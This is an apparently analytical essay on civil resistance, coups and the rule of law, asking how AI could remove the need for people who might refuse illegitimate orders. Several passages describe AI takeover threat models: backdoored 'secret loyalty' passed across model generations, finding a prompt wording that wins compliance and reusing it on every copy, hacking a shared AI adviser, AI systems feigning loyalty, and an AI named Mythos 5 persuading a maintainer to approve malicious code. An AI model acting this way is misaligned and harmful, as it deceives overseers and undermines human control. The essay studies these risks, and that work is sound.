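Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, end an occupation or win independence. Peaceful campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The study also recorded whether the security forces had defected, which it defined as a large-scale breakdown in carrying out the government's orders, so a few desertions did not count.

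When a government used violence against a campaign, defections more than quadrupled the chances of success. Among peaceful campaigns alone, the figure was 46 times. This is a ratio of odds, since 46 times any probability above about 2% would exceed 100%. If a peaceful campaign had a one-in-three chance of success without defections, its odds would be 1 to 2, and multiplying them by 46 gives 23 to 1, or a 96% chance.

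A number this large, from only 94 campaigns, is not precise. Chenoweth and Stephan estimated in a later book that defections raise the probability of success by 60%, according to E-International Relations' review, *Why Civil Resistance Works*. Soldiers may also desert because they see that the government is about to fall, in which case the campaign's success partly explains the defections. Stephan and Chenoweth accept that their data can't establish which came first. They also worry that the list omits campaigns that governments crushed before anyone noticed them.

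Peaceful campaigns can also succeed without defection by soldiers, which occurred in only 52% of the successful ones. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that in some of the other successful campaigns, including several in 1989, civil servants or other civilians withdrew their support instead.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials announced a state of emergency and tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They included the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. Tanks entered Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Soviet republic of Russia, organised resistance from the republic's parliament building, known as the White House. Large crowds gathered to protect it. The troops never stormed the building, and they withdrew on 21 August.

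Several officers soon became heroes. Yeltsin said that about 20 commanders of the KGB's elite Alpha Group had refused to storm the White House, although their superiors bullied them one by one and threatened them with execution (Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says Yes to 20 Men*). Pavel Grachev, who commanded the paratroopers, said that he and all his deputies had refused an order to arrest Yeltsin (The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup*). Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* reports that one of Grachev's generals had the tanks outside the White House turn their turrets away from it.

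The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995) gives a less flattering account, in which virtually all the top commanders carried out the plotters' orders and only a few troops went over to Yeltsin. Grachev attended two planning sessions before the coup and, on 20 August, the meeting that planned the attack on the White House. He later testified that he thought it a "dubious idea" but kept his opinion to himself. Another general at the meeting confirmed that nobody refused.

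Kuran's theory predicts a meeting like this one, where men with private doubts all appeared to agree. But some of them were preparing to change sides. Grachev and the head of the air force, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, secretly promised Yeltsin that they would disobey an order to attack. On the night of 20 August, Yazov heard how large the crowds were and halted the troops. The institute concludes that he feared a bloodbath and perhaps a civil war, and that commanders who had been willing to move soldiers into Moscow balked at using them against civilians.

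These accounts are partly compatible, since the Alpha commanders could have refused even though most of the army did not. But the officers had reason to exaggerate their resistance. Shaposhnikov became defence minister within days, and Grachev held the same post the following year. Because Yazov never ordered the attack, nobody knows how many would have obeyed. Reluctance did more than open mutiny to stop the plan, as it later did in Seoul. It mattered because the crowd had made it impossible for the plotters to take the building without killing many people.

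### Most people obey

In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The stranger was an actor and the shocks were fake. In one of the best-known versions, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest setting, although they faced no punishment for stopping. Volunteers were much more likely to refuse after seeing others do so. When two actors posing as volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 continued to the highest setting.

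Atrocities have rarely failed because too few people would carry them out. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told about 500 men that they were to shoot the Jews of the village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen stepped forward. More dropped out once the shooting began, but the battalion killed around 1,500 people that day. The men who declined were not punished, so fear of punishment does not explain why the others took part. Many probably did not want to look weak or leave the shooting to their comrades, and some killed willingly.

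Governments can also make refusal less likely by choosing which soldiers they send. Soldiers who share a language and a religion with a crowd are more likely to hesitate than soldiers from far away. In 1991 Indonesian troops in occupied East Timor fired on a peaceful funeral procession and killed more than 200 people. Stephan and Chenoweth treat this massacre as a turning point for the independence movement, because a British film-maker recorded it and the footage caused outrage abroad. Indonesia still stayed in East Timor for another eight years.

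Refusal can also work against the law. In March 1920, right-wing troops marched into Berlin to install the politician Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. The army's leaders refused to fire on fellow soldiers, so the elected government had to flee. Civil servants then refused to work for Kapp, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. This resistance forced him to give up within a week.

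Refusal is an unreliable check. It works best when the order is plainly illegal and the people told to carry it out resemble the victims and can see others refusing. But rulers can't be sure in advance who will obey, and that uncertainty probably stops them from giving many orders.

### Replacing the people who might refuse

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *gradual disempowerment* for a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over people's work. It can happen without a malicious person or a scheming AI agent. Companies replace workers because machines are cheaper, and governments replace officials and soldiers because rival governments are doing so. Each replacement may be sensible by itself, but a state that no longer needs its citizens' work, taxes or military service has less reason to educate them, listen to them or keep them content.

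Countries that live on income from natural resources such as oil, which political scientists call *rentier states*, are a partial precedent. A government that gets its money from oil instead of taxpayers can pay off the army and the elite and ignore most other people. Kulveit and colleagues expect taxes on AI companies to have a similar effect, since a government could grow rich while its citizens earned almost nothing.

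The comparison has weaknesses. Norway has a great deal of oil and a healthy democracy, though it was a democracy before it found the oil, and scholars disagree about how much oil harms democracy elsewhere. But the comparison also understates the danger in one respect, because even oil states need people. In late 1978, striking oil workers cut off most of Iran's exports, and the Shah left the country in January 1979. A government whose wells, refineries and police ran themselves would not have had to worry about such a strike.

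Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes a faster danger, in which one leader deliberately uses AI to take over. The paper considers systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such a workforce could be loyal to one person. A president might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military robots obey him. If engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, some robots may follow an illegal order.

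The loyalty could also be secret. Forethought imagines the head of an AI company who has replaced most of his researchers with obedient AI systems. He tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on. Eventually the army buys robots built with the company's AI, and the robots pass the army's tests. At an ordinary company, a plan like this would involve many engineers, any of whom might expose it.

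If 50 people know about a plot and each independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If AI systems do most of the work and never expose the plot, and only five people know about it, the chance falls to about 10%.

A coup doesn't require full automation either. In the example of the ten soldiers, if an obedient robot replaced only the man with threshold 0, the other nine would fire, because each of them is waiting for someone else to refuse first. Forethought notes that human coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening.

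If most officers relied on the same AI adviser, plotters who hacked it could use it to tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded. The plotters would be doing what Singh calls "making a fact", but without needing a radio station. The claim would also be harder to contradict, because each officer would hear it privately from a source he trusted.

### Machines that refuse

One reply is that AI systems could refuse instead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. According to the document, people who seized power illegitimately have historically needed soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure of power requires,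 and to refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should ask whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether the action is open or secret. Claude must never help with the most flagrant attempts to gain power illegitimately. If it becomes persuaded that it should help one group gain outsized power, it should treat this as a strong sign that someone has manipulated it.

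If this training works, it removes the coordination problem. A system with a threshold of 0 refuses whether or not others do, and so do its copies. The threat of prison doesn't deter it, and it has no family for the police to threaten. A thousand copies could refuse the same order at once, which almost never happens in a human army.

But copies of an AI system could also all obey at once. A leader can try thousands of wordings of an order in private, and if the system accepts one, he can use it on every copy. An officer who tested his men's loyalty that way would soon cause a mutiny or a scandal. Forethought acknowledges that making AI systems resist determined manipulation is hard, and recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers so that one flaw or secret loyalty does not affect every system. This helps less if one developer's systems make up enough of the army to carry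 out a coup.

The constitution also provides for refusal more fully than for exposing wrongdoing. Its absolute rules restrict Claude's own actions but do not require it to stop anyone else. In an example where Claude discovers a huge fraud by a client, the document advises caution about acting alone, because Claude may lack context and often can't check its evidence. This is reasonable for a system that talks to millions of people, since even a low rate of false accusations would harm many of them. But an AI system that quietly refuses to falsify the accounts does not replace an employee who tells a journalist about the fraud.

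Some critics doubt that a company's promise to build an AI that can disobey is much of a safeguard. An article in Lawfare argues that a real constitution limits rulers to protect the people they govern, and that Anthropic's document does not set out to do this. The company wrote the text, trains the model and can change both. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, observes that people usually grant a right of conscientious objection to those with genuine moral commitments, such as soldiers and doctors. It is unclear whether Claude has any, but a machine without a conscience could still block a coup if it refused reliably. It matters more who can retrain it. A general can't change his soldiers' consciences overnight, but whoever controls an AI system's training may be able to do something close to that.

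### Keeping people in the chain of command

Governments could also reserve certain jobs for humans. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A law could extend the idea to arrests, opening fire on civilians or running elections. Forethought proposes a related rule for military AI that would prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Orders would need to pass through several officials or get approval from more than one.

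A leader planning a coup could ignore such laws, but he would first have to change the software, dismiss the officials or fill their posts with friends. Each step takes time and warns people. The rules would work badly if the human role became a formality. Someone who has to approve a machine's decision every four seconds will refuse few of them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect competition to weaken such rules, because a state that insists on human soldiers may fear losing to one that doesn't.

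AI may never replace everyone. Machines have taken over many tasks before, and people moved to others. Kulveit and colleagues think AI is different because it may do the new tasks better too. But even if AI did 95% of the work, the people who did the other 5% could have great power if nothing ran without them, as Iran's oil workers did although they were a tiny part of the population. For example, people may still have to repair the power lines that supply the data centres.

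Refusal to work or obey orders protects people better against gradual disempowerment than against a coup. Technicians who stop repairing power lines can cripple a government over several weeks, but a coup may be over by morning. A small group of essential workers is also easier to bribe, watch or threaten than a large one. A useful test of any job is whether someone in it could stop an illegal order on the night it is given.

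### A leader's AI and an AI acting for itself

Training AI systems to refuse bad orders helps when a human leader uses AI to seize power, because the danger is that the AI will obey him. It doesn't help against a misaligned AI agent that obeys no one and plans to seize power for itself. Only people or other AI systems can refuse to help such an agent. During the British cybersecurity test, for example, Mythos 5 had to persuade a human maintainer, who could refuse, to approve its malicious code.

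An AI system that always obeys its developer is easier to correct if its goals are bad, but it will also help a developer who wants to be a dictator. A system that follows its own judgement might stop the dictator, but it might also resist people trying to fix a real fault in it. Anthropic tries to avoid this choice by letting Claude refuse to act while forbidding it to undermine appropriate human oversight. Claude would be like a soldier who won't fire but hands over his rifle when asked. This is probably safer while nobody can verify what goals an AI system has, but it lets a leader who controls the training replace a model that refuses with a more obedient one.

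The two dangers can also combine. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI systems that only pretend to be loyal to him. The coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. By then he would have dismissed the soldiers and officials who could have refused the systems' orders.

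## Whether law binds the powerful only when power is balanced

South Africa's President Zuma and the East India Company both gave way to someone who could hurt them and whom they did not control. Some political scientists think powerful agents obey the law only for this reason.

The argument relies on a *balance of power*, a situation in which no party could defeat all the others combined, so each has reason to keep the rules. The strong version of the thesis is that law binds a powerful agent only while such a balance lasts. If that is right, no institution could restrain an AI agent that had become stronger than everyone else together. The weak version is that a balance helps, but habit or belief in the law can also lead a powerful agent to obey. In that case an institution might restrain such an AI agent, but relying on it to do so would be risky.

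Maravall and Przeworski (2003), in *Democracy and the Rule of Law*, defend something close to the strong form. They call the view that governments follow rules because the rules are law "a figment of the imagination of jurists". Their main argument is that orderly behaviour does not prove obedience. If every shop on a street closes at six because no customers come later, a visitor may wrongly suspect a by-law. Similarly, a president who leaves office after losing an election may seem to be obeying the constitution when he is leaving because he expects to lose a fight if he stays.

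### Why the untouched group stays out

People with enough power to stop a ruler may not use it. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast, 1997) treats this as a coordination problem among citizens. Suppose a country has two groups, farmers and merchants, each with wealth worth 8. The ruler seizes 6 from the farmers, leaving them with 2. He has to give it back if both groups challenge him, but not if only one does. Each group that challenges him loses 1.

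| | Merchants join | Merchants stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers challenge | Farmers 7, merchants 7 | Farmers 1, merchants 8 |
| Farmers give in | Farmers 2, merchants 7 | Farmers 2, merchants 8 |

Whatever the farmers do, the merchants have 8 if they stay out and 7 if they join. The farmers can foresee this, so they give in, because they would lose another 1 by challenging the ruler without any hope of winning. The ruler could make himself even safer by giving the merchants 2 of the 6 he took, so that they would have 10. The two groups together could defeat the ruler, so this country has a balance of power, but that balance does not protect the farmers.

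The result can change if the same people expect to face one another again. The ruler may try to seize the merchants' property next year. If the merchants did not help the farmers this year, the farmers will have no reason to help them, and the merchants will lose 6. Suppose a successful challenge now would deter the ruler from trying again. Joining it costs the merchants 1, so it is worthwhile if they would otherwise face more than a one-in-six chance of losing 6 later. And a ruler who expects both groups to challenge him will not seize anything, so neither group has to bear the cost of a challenge. His respect for their property is then *self-enforcing*, which means that every party finds it worthwhile to keep the rule, given what the others will do.

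Repetition makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the merchants expect the farmers to desert them next year whatever happens, they will stay out today. Soldiers deciding whether to fire on a crowd face the same difficulty, since each needs to know what the others will do.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as an attack. Farmers may see a new land tax as robbery, while merchants think it is overdue. Maravall and Przeworski explain that, for Weingast, a constitution helps because everyone can watch for the same breach. A rule that no tax is valid without a vote in parliament works much better for this than a rule that taxes must be fair, because everyone can find out whether parliament voted, while each group has its own idea of fairness. The written rule therefore matters a great deal in Weingast's theory, even though nobody in it obeys out of duty. *A Postscript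 to “Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law”* (2003), also in *Democracy and the Rule of Law*, says that officials obey the law because breaking it puts their political future at risk.

In this model, everyone can see what the ruler has done. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2006) examines what happens when each citizen knows only how he has fared. If small protests go unnoticed, the ruler can take everything, because nobody who has suffered can tell whether enough others have suffered too. Regular elections help because when a ruler cancels one, everyone learns of it at the same time and knows that everyone else has. When an election is held, the results also show how many people are unhappy with the ruler, which no citizen could have discovered alone.

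Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to communities without a government that can punish people. Members can still punish an offender by refusing to deal with him, as long as they agree on who has offended. In their model, this works only if the rules have qualities that people admire in law anyway, such as being public, clear, stable and general.

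### England after 1688

Seventeenth-century England looks much like Weingast's model. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast 1989) describes how the Stuart kings, chronically short of money, took it wherever they could. They forced rich subjects to lend to them, and did not repay a 1617 loan until 1628. They dismissed judges who ruled against them. James I offered the title of baronet for £1,095 and promised to sell only a fixed number, but he sold more, and by 1622 the price had dropped to £220. In 1640, Charles I's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had put in the Tower of London for safety.

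A civil war, the execution of Charles I and eleven years without a king did not settle the matter. After the monarchy returned in 1660, the Crown rewrote the charters of many boroughs to keep its opponents, the Whigs, out of Parliament. In the mid-1680s, only one of the 104 members elected by the boroughs with new charters was a Whig. The king's Tory supporters had little reason to object. James II would probably have been safer if he had kept attacking one group at a time, but he turned on the Tories too, and they joined the Whigs to remove him in the Glorious Revolution of 1688.

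The two parties had help from William of Orange, the Dutch leader who replaced James. He landed with roughly 15,000 troops, and some of James's officers deserted to William. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I in the earlier civil war would probably have failed if he had had a standing army, as the kings of France and Spain did.

The winners ensured that William could not rule as James had. He could no longer raise taxes, suspend laws or dismiss judges on his own, and Parliament gained the right to check how he spent its money. In return, Parliament gave him enough revenue to govern and to fight a major war against France. North and Weingast argue that this bargain was self-enforcing because Parliament's side had already dethroned two kings, which made the threat to remove a third believable, and because William could get more money by working with Parliament than by robbing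 its members. Lenders seem to have trusted the arrangement, since government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697.

A king who hopes to borrow again has some reason to repay his debts, but North and Weingast explain why this was not enough. A king fighting for survival cares much less about future loans than about winning the current war. He may also find another lender. England's Jews had some protection while Edward I needed their loans, but he confiscated their wealth in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale and he could borrow from them instead.

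Parliament could have become a plunderer itself, and no court could strike down its laws. According to North and Weingast, it was less dangerous than the king partly because its members' varied interests made it harder for them to agree on favours for a few. But these members represented people with property, and the bargain gave them no similar reason to protect the poor.

Other scholars doubt that 1688 changed so much. *Design and Evolution in Institutional Development* (Murrell, 2009) argues that the English Bill of Rights of 1689 was insignificant. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) summarises the criticisms that the most important reforms had come gradually before the revolution, and that neither interest rates on government debt nor the protection of property improved sharply after it. It responds by pointing to a different set of constitutional reforms.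 The growth in borrowing is also ambiguous evidence, because William had an expensive war to pay for. If power had moved towards Parliament gradually, the balance thesis could still be true, but the design of the settlement would explain less.

### Rulers who need people

Holmes (2003), in *Lineages of the Rule of Law*, follows Machiavelli in arguing that rulers accept law mainly to win cooperation, rather than out of fear of rebellion. A king who faces an invasion needs soldiers who will fight and subjects who will pay taxes, and both are more willing to help if he keeps his promises to them. He may even tolerate criticism, because people who are afraid to speak won't warn him about his mistakes.

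This explanation requires only that the king be worse off without the willing help of soldiers or taxpayers, not that they could defeat him. It therefore applies to many more people than a theory about who would win a civil war, but it implies little protection for anyone the king can do without. Maravall and Przeworski conclude that law best protects the groups that could also defend themselves outside it.

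Holmes expects the rule of law to grow or shrink as a ruler's needs change. He concluded from studying Russia, where rigged auctions had made the oligarchs rich, that rulers who gain more from unpredictability will reject the rule of law. He is more hopeful about what happens once law is established. When a few strong groups find the courts useful, others organise to use them too, and no single group can monopolise the law.

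*A Conceptual Framework for Interpreting Recorded Human History* (North, Wallis and Weingast, 2006) begins with societies in which many people have their own fighters. These societies keep the peace by giving such people privileges. For example, a lord with a private army might receive the customs revenue of a port. He has a reason not to start a war, because war would stop trade and he would lose the money. *Why Developing Countries Prove so Resistant to the Rule of Law* calls this system the "natural state". Its law is personal. The lord has rights because of who he is, and a fisherman in the same port can't claim them.

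In later work, North and his co-authors described three conditions that must be met before law can become impersonal, treating everyone in the same position alike. Powerful people must accept law in their dealings with one another. Organisations must be able to outlive their members, so that a new king still owes what the old one borrowed. And the political system must control all the armed forces, so that no lord has troops of his own.

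The military condition fits poorly with the balance thesis. Lords with their own armies can help restrain one another, but once every soldier belongs to one army, its commanders could defeat everyone else. If they still obey the law, either something other than force restrains them or the balance of power now exists within the army.

### Thompson and Hart

A written constitution alone does not restrain anyone for long. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimate that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of sixteen years. At that rate, only one in eight would last 48 years. Some thinkers who knew this history well still denied that law only reflects power.

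One of them was the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson. His book *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) is about the Black Act of 1723, which made about fifty offences punishable by death, including hunting deer with a blackened face. Thompson concluded that England's rulers used the act to protect their own property and positions. But he rejected the view of many fellow Marxists that law was only a tool of the ruling class, and he called the rule of law "an unqualified human good". He argued that rulers who justify their power by appealing to law must sometimes obey it when they would rather not, or people will stop believing the justification.

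Eighteenth-century courts sometimes protected people with little power. In 1762 the king's messengers broke into the house of the writer John Entick and took his papers, on the orders of Lord Halifax, a minister. Entick sued them, and a jury awarded him £300. In 1765 the judges held that no law allowed a minister to order such a search. The government accepted the ruling, even though it had an army and Entick did not.

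A defender of the strong form could reply that wealthy men also disliked having ministers search their desks, so a balance among the powerful really protected Entick. This is plausible, but law still helps explain why the protection reached a writer. Courts have to give general reasons for their decisions, so the judges could not easily have protected a duke's papers and left a writer's exposed. Maravall and Przeworski similarly joke that a higher court would not explain a ruling by saying that it was Friday, because the lower courts would not follow it. The need for general reasons can spread protection from strong people to weak ones, but it did not save the men who hunted deer in disguise, because the Black Act was also general.

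The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected to treating law as a set of threats. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he considers a gunman who orders someone to hand over his money. Hart says the victim is obliged to pay but does not have an obligation to. People who accept a rule treat it as a reason to act and to criticise anyone who breaks it, whereas a person who only fears punishment tries to predict when it will come. Hart thought a legal system could exist even if ordinary citizens obeyed out of fear, but only if officials treated certain rules as the shared standard for their work.

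Hart's argument is a problem for the strong form, because power over people consists largely of their obedience. A general can't overpower a battalion by himself. He is powerful because his soldiers accept the rule that makes him their commander, and so treat his orders as reasons to act. A theorist therefore can't measure everyone's power first and then work out which rules will hold, since that power depends partly on the rules. The argument would apply less to someone whose power came from machines, which might obey him without accepting any rule.

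Some evidence suggests that individuals care about more than punishment. Hadfield and Weingast cite research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people are more likely to obey rules they think treat them fairly. Experiments in many cultures have also found that people will punish bad behaviour at their own expense. But an organisation can have these attitudes, like shame and guilt, only through its members.

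### Armies that could seize power and do not

In most democracies, the army could probably defeat everybody else in the country, but it usually takes orders from politicians, including those its officers dislike. In April 1951 President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in the Korean War and was much more popular than Truman. MacArthur gave up his command, flew home and made a speech to Congress.

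Military tradition explains only part of this restraint. India and Pakistan divided the British colonial army between them in 1947, so their officers had much the same training. Pakistan's generals took power in 1958, 1977 and 1999, but India's never have. India had a stronger ruling party. Its government also made a coup harder to organise by replacing its commanders-in-chief with separate chiefs for the army, navy and air force, none of whom commanded the others, and by building up large police forces outside the army's control.

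In Spain, the army's obedience was in doubt for several years after the dictator Francisco Franco died in 1975. *Spain From Dictatorship to Democracy and Poverty to Prosperity* (2019) describes military threats to the new democracy in that period as "ever-present". On 23 February 1981, about 200 armed civil guards stormed parliament and held its members hostage, while a general in Valencia sent tanks into the streets. Other commanders waited to see what would happen. King Juan Carlos telephoned them, then appeared on television in uniform and ordered the armed forces to uphold the constitution. The coup collapsed the next day.

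The king had no second army to defeat the plotters. Some officers probably obeyed him because the constitution made him their commander-in-chief, and others because Franco had chosen him. Still others may have realised, when they saw him on television, that the plot would fail. Spain later secured civilian control by thoroughly restructuring its armed forces, with wide public support for the government and the rule of law.

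Chile fits the strong form better, because its army accepted the law while the law was not enforced against it. General Augusto Pinochet, who had taken power in a coup, lost a referendum on his rule in 1988 and allowed an election the next year. *Power, Rules, and Compliance*, another chapter in *Democracy and the Rule of Law*, quotes his warning a few weeks before the vote: "if someone touches one of my men, the rule of law is over". He handed over the presidency in 1990 but remained head of the army until 1998.

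Supporters of the strong form can also explain obedient armies. Singh argues that each officer wants to join whichever side the others will join. If so, officers who expect one another to obey the government won't start a plot. In that case, the balance of power is inside the army, among officers who can't be sure the others would join them in a plot.

This explains well why coups are rare in some countries, but it also supports much of the opposing view. The officers could take over if they all acted together. They don't because each expects the others to respect the constitution, and the simplest reason to expect this is that many of them do. If such expectations count as a "balance of power", the strong form hardly differs from the weak one. If they don't, armies that obey much weaker civilians are a counterexample to the strong form. The evidence therefore favours the weak form, though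 India's precautions suggest that sensible governments don't rely only on their officers' respect for the law.

### When one side keeps getting stronger

All these arrangements are harder to maintain when one side's power is growing. Suppose people and an AI agent share a prize worth 100 each year. The law gives 30 to the agent and 70 to people. Either side can break the law and fight for the whole prize, but a fight destroys a fifth of it, so the winner gets 80.

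At first the agent would have a 10% chance of winning. A breach is worth 0.1 × 80 = 8 to it, so it does much better by obeying and taking its legal share of 30. Later its chance of winning rises to 80%, while its goals and the law stay the same. A breach is now worth 0.8 × 80 = 64, so the legal share of 30 is no longer enough to keep it obedient.

| | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of winning a fight | 10% | 80% |
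| Value of a fight to the agent | 8 | 64 |
| Value of a fight to people | 72 | 16 |
| Agent's share that gives neither side a reason to fight | 8 to 28 | 64 to 84 |

No fixed share works in both periods. A share of 30 is slightly too large even at first, because it leaves people with 70 when they could expect 72 from a fight. Fearon describes a similar condition that Przeworski proposed for democracy. A party will accept elections only if its chance of winning them is close enough to its chance of taking power by force. The more a fight would destroy, the bigger the gap the party will tolerate.

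People could offer the agent a larger share later, but if they expect it to grow stronger, they may prefer to fight while they are still likely to win. Suppose the agent is weak this year and strong next year, and whoever wins a fight this year gets 80 in both years. Fighting now is worth 72 + 72 = 144 to people. If they keep the peace, they get 70 this year and at most 36 next year, for a total of at most 106. Even if the agent gave them its whole share this year, they would get at most 136.

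The agent would much rather avoid this fight, which is worth only 16 to it over the two years. It could promise to take just 25 each year. That would give it 50 and leave people with 150, so both sides would be better off than if they fought. But next year the agent could expect 64 from breaking its promise, so people have no reason to believe it. This is the *commitment problem*, in which a party whose strength is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's bargain.

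Powell (2004) argues that the same mechanism underlies several kinds of costly conflict, and that the danger comes from large, rapid changes in relative power. If the agent's chance of winning rose only from 10% to 20%, a breach next year would be worth 16 to it. A fixed share of 20 would then satisfy the agent in both years and give people 160, more than the 144 they could expect from fighting.

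Slow growth makes a fight less likely, but it doesn't preserve the original bargain. If the agent's chance of winning rises to 80% over many years, its share will have to rise to at least 64, leaving people with 36 or less even if nobody ever breaks a rule.

A group that is about to lose its strength can sometimes protect itself by changing who makes the rules. Fearon describes a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, when they happen to be well organised. The rich could promise to pay higher taxes, but the poor know the rich may break the promise once the threat has passed. So the rich give the poor the vote, which the poor can still use when they can no longer threaten a revolution. People who face an increasingly powerful AI agent would be in the position of the poor. They could set up lasting institutions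 while they are strong, but the institutions would help only if the agent could not abolish them later.

To keep the agent obedient at a share of 30, people would have to make a breach worth less than 30 to it. They could hold its chance of winning below 37.5%, perhaps with the help of rival agents. A more destructive fight would also make a breach worth less. If the agent still needed people to run the power stations, and their refusal to work destroyed 63 of the 100, an 80% chance of winning the remaining 37 would be worth slightly less than 30.

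The agent might also obey because it accepted the law as a reason to act, as Hart's officials do. But it would have to value obedience at more than 34 to give up the extra gain if it had an 80% chance of winning, and at more than 50 if it were certain to win.

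## Great powers and international law

The United States, China and Russia have large armies and nuclear weapons, so no court can send anyone to overpower them. They are therefore the closest precedent for an AI agent that has grown stronger than the people trying to check it. These states break some of the most important rules of international law, but they also obey many that are inconvenient to them, which would be surprising if law bound only those whom others could defeat.

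### How a judgment is supposed to take effect

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) decides legal disputes between states, but only if both have consented. States can consent to a single case or sign a treaty that sends disputes about it to the court. They can also declare in advance that they accept the court's jurisdiction in disputes with any state that has made the same declaration. Fewer than half of the UN's 193 members have done so.

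Under the UN Charter, a state that loses a case must comply. If it refuses, the winner can turn to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The Council has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom) can veto a resolution. By August 2026, Russia (including its years as the Soviet Union) had blocked 162 resolutions and the United States had blocked 95, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the UN Security Council Do?* France and the United Kingdom have not used the veto since 1989.

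A permanent member can also veto the enforcement of a judgment against itself. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain from some votes on settling it peacefully, but not from votes on enforcing a judgment. The sausage-casing company had no comparable power to stop the Scottish court's officers from collecting its fine.

The countries that founded the UN in 1945 accepted this gap because the great powers would not have joined without a veto. The United States had never joined the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, and Japan and Germany had left it. Nuclear weapons have since added another reason to accept the gap, because a Security Council that ordered force against a nuclear power might start the kind of war it exists to prevent.

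### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government under Daniel Ortega. In early 1984 the CIA helped lay mines in Nicaraguan harbours, and on 9 April Nicaragua sued the United States.

The United States had accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 and promised six months' notice before ending its consent. Expecting Nicaragua's suit, it announced three days before the filing that its consent no longer covered disputes with Central American states. In May 1984 the court ordered the United States to stop blocking Nicaragua's ports, and the American judge agreed with that part of the order. In November the court ruled that the six months' notice still applied, so it could hear the case. The United States then withdrew from the proceedings and, later in 1985, ended its general consent.

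The ICJ continued the case without the United States. In June 1986, in *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, it rejected the American defence that the United States had been helping Nicaragua's neighbours defend themselves. It held that the United States had unlawfully used force, intervened in Nicaragua's affairs and interrupted peaceful shipping. The court ruled that the United States had to stop and pay for the damage. Two days before the judgment, the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras $100 million.

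Nicaragua took the judgment to the Security Council. In July and again in October, eleven members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply, three abstained, and the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote and none has a veto, backed Nicaragua by 94 votes to 3, but it can only make recommendations.

Nicaragua had asked for at least $370 million, but the court left the amount to a later stage, in which the United States also refused to take part. Ortega lost the 1990 election to Violeta Chamorro, whom the United States supported and whose government needed American aid. Nicaragua dropped the case in September 1991, before the court had set an amount, and the United States never paid anything.

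A rule existed, the breach was public and an independent court judged it, but nobody could make the United States accept a sanction. The US Congress achieved more than the court did. The Senate condemned the mining of Nicaragua's harbours by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua sued, a month before the court's first order, and Congress cut off military aid to the Contras later that year. But Congress restored the aid in 1986, so it was not a dependable enforcer of international law.

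### The South China Sea

China claims rights over most of the South China Sea, inside a boundary on its maps called the nine-dash line. In 1996 it joined the UN's Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets one member take another to arbitration over many disputes without further consent. The Philippines took China to arbitration in 2013, but China refused to take part.

In July 2016 five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources in the South China Sea beyond what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows. They also found that China had violated the Philippines' rights by interfering with its fishing and by building an artificial island on Mischief Reef, which lies within 200 nautical miles of the Philippine coast. The convention gives the arbitrators no way to enforce their ruling.

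China called the ruling null and void and kept its island. Its coastguard has continued to block Philippine boats and fire water cannon at them. Weak states still have to deal with strong ones after beating them in court. The Philippines' new president, Rodrigo Duterte, set the award aside in the hope of Chinese investment, much as Chamorro's government had dropped Nicaragua's claim against the United States.

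The Philippines took up the award again under Duterte's successor, and the United States, Japan and others cite it when they reject China's claims. The award gives these states a common account of what China may not do, which helps them act together, but it has not made China remove anything it built.

### Russia since 2022

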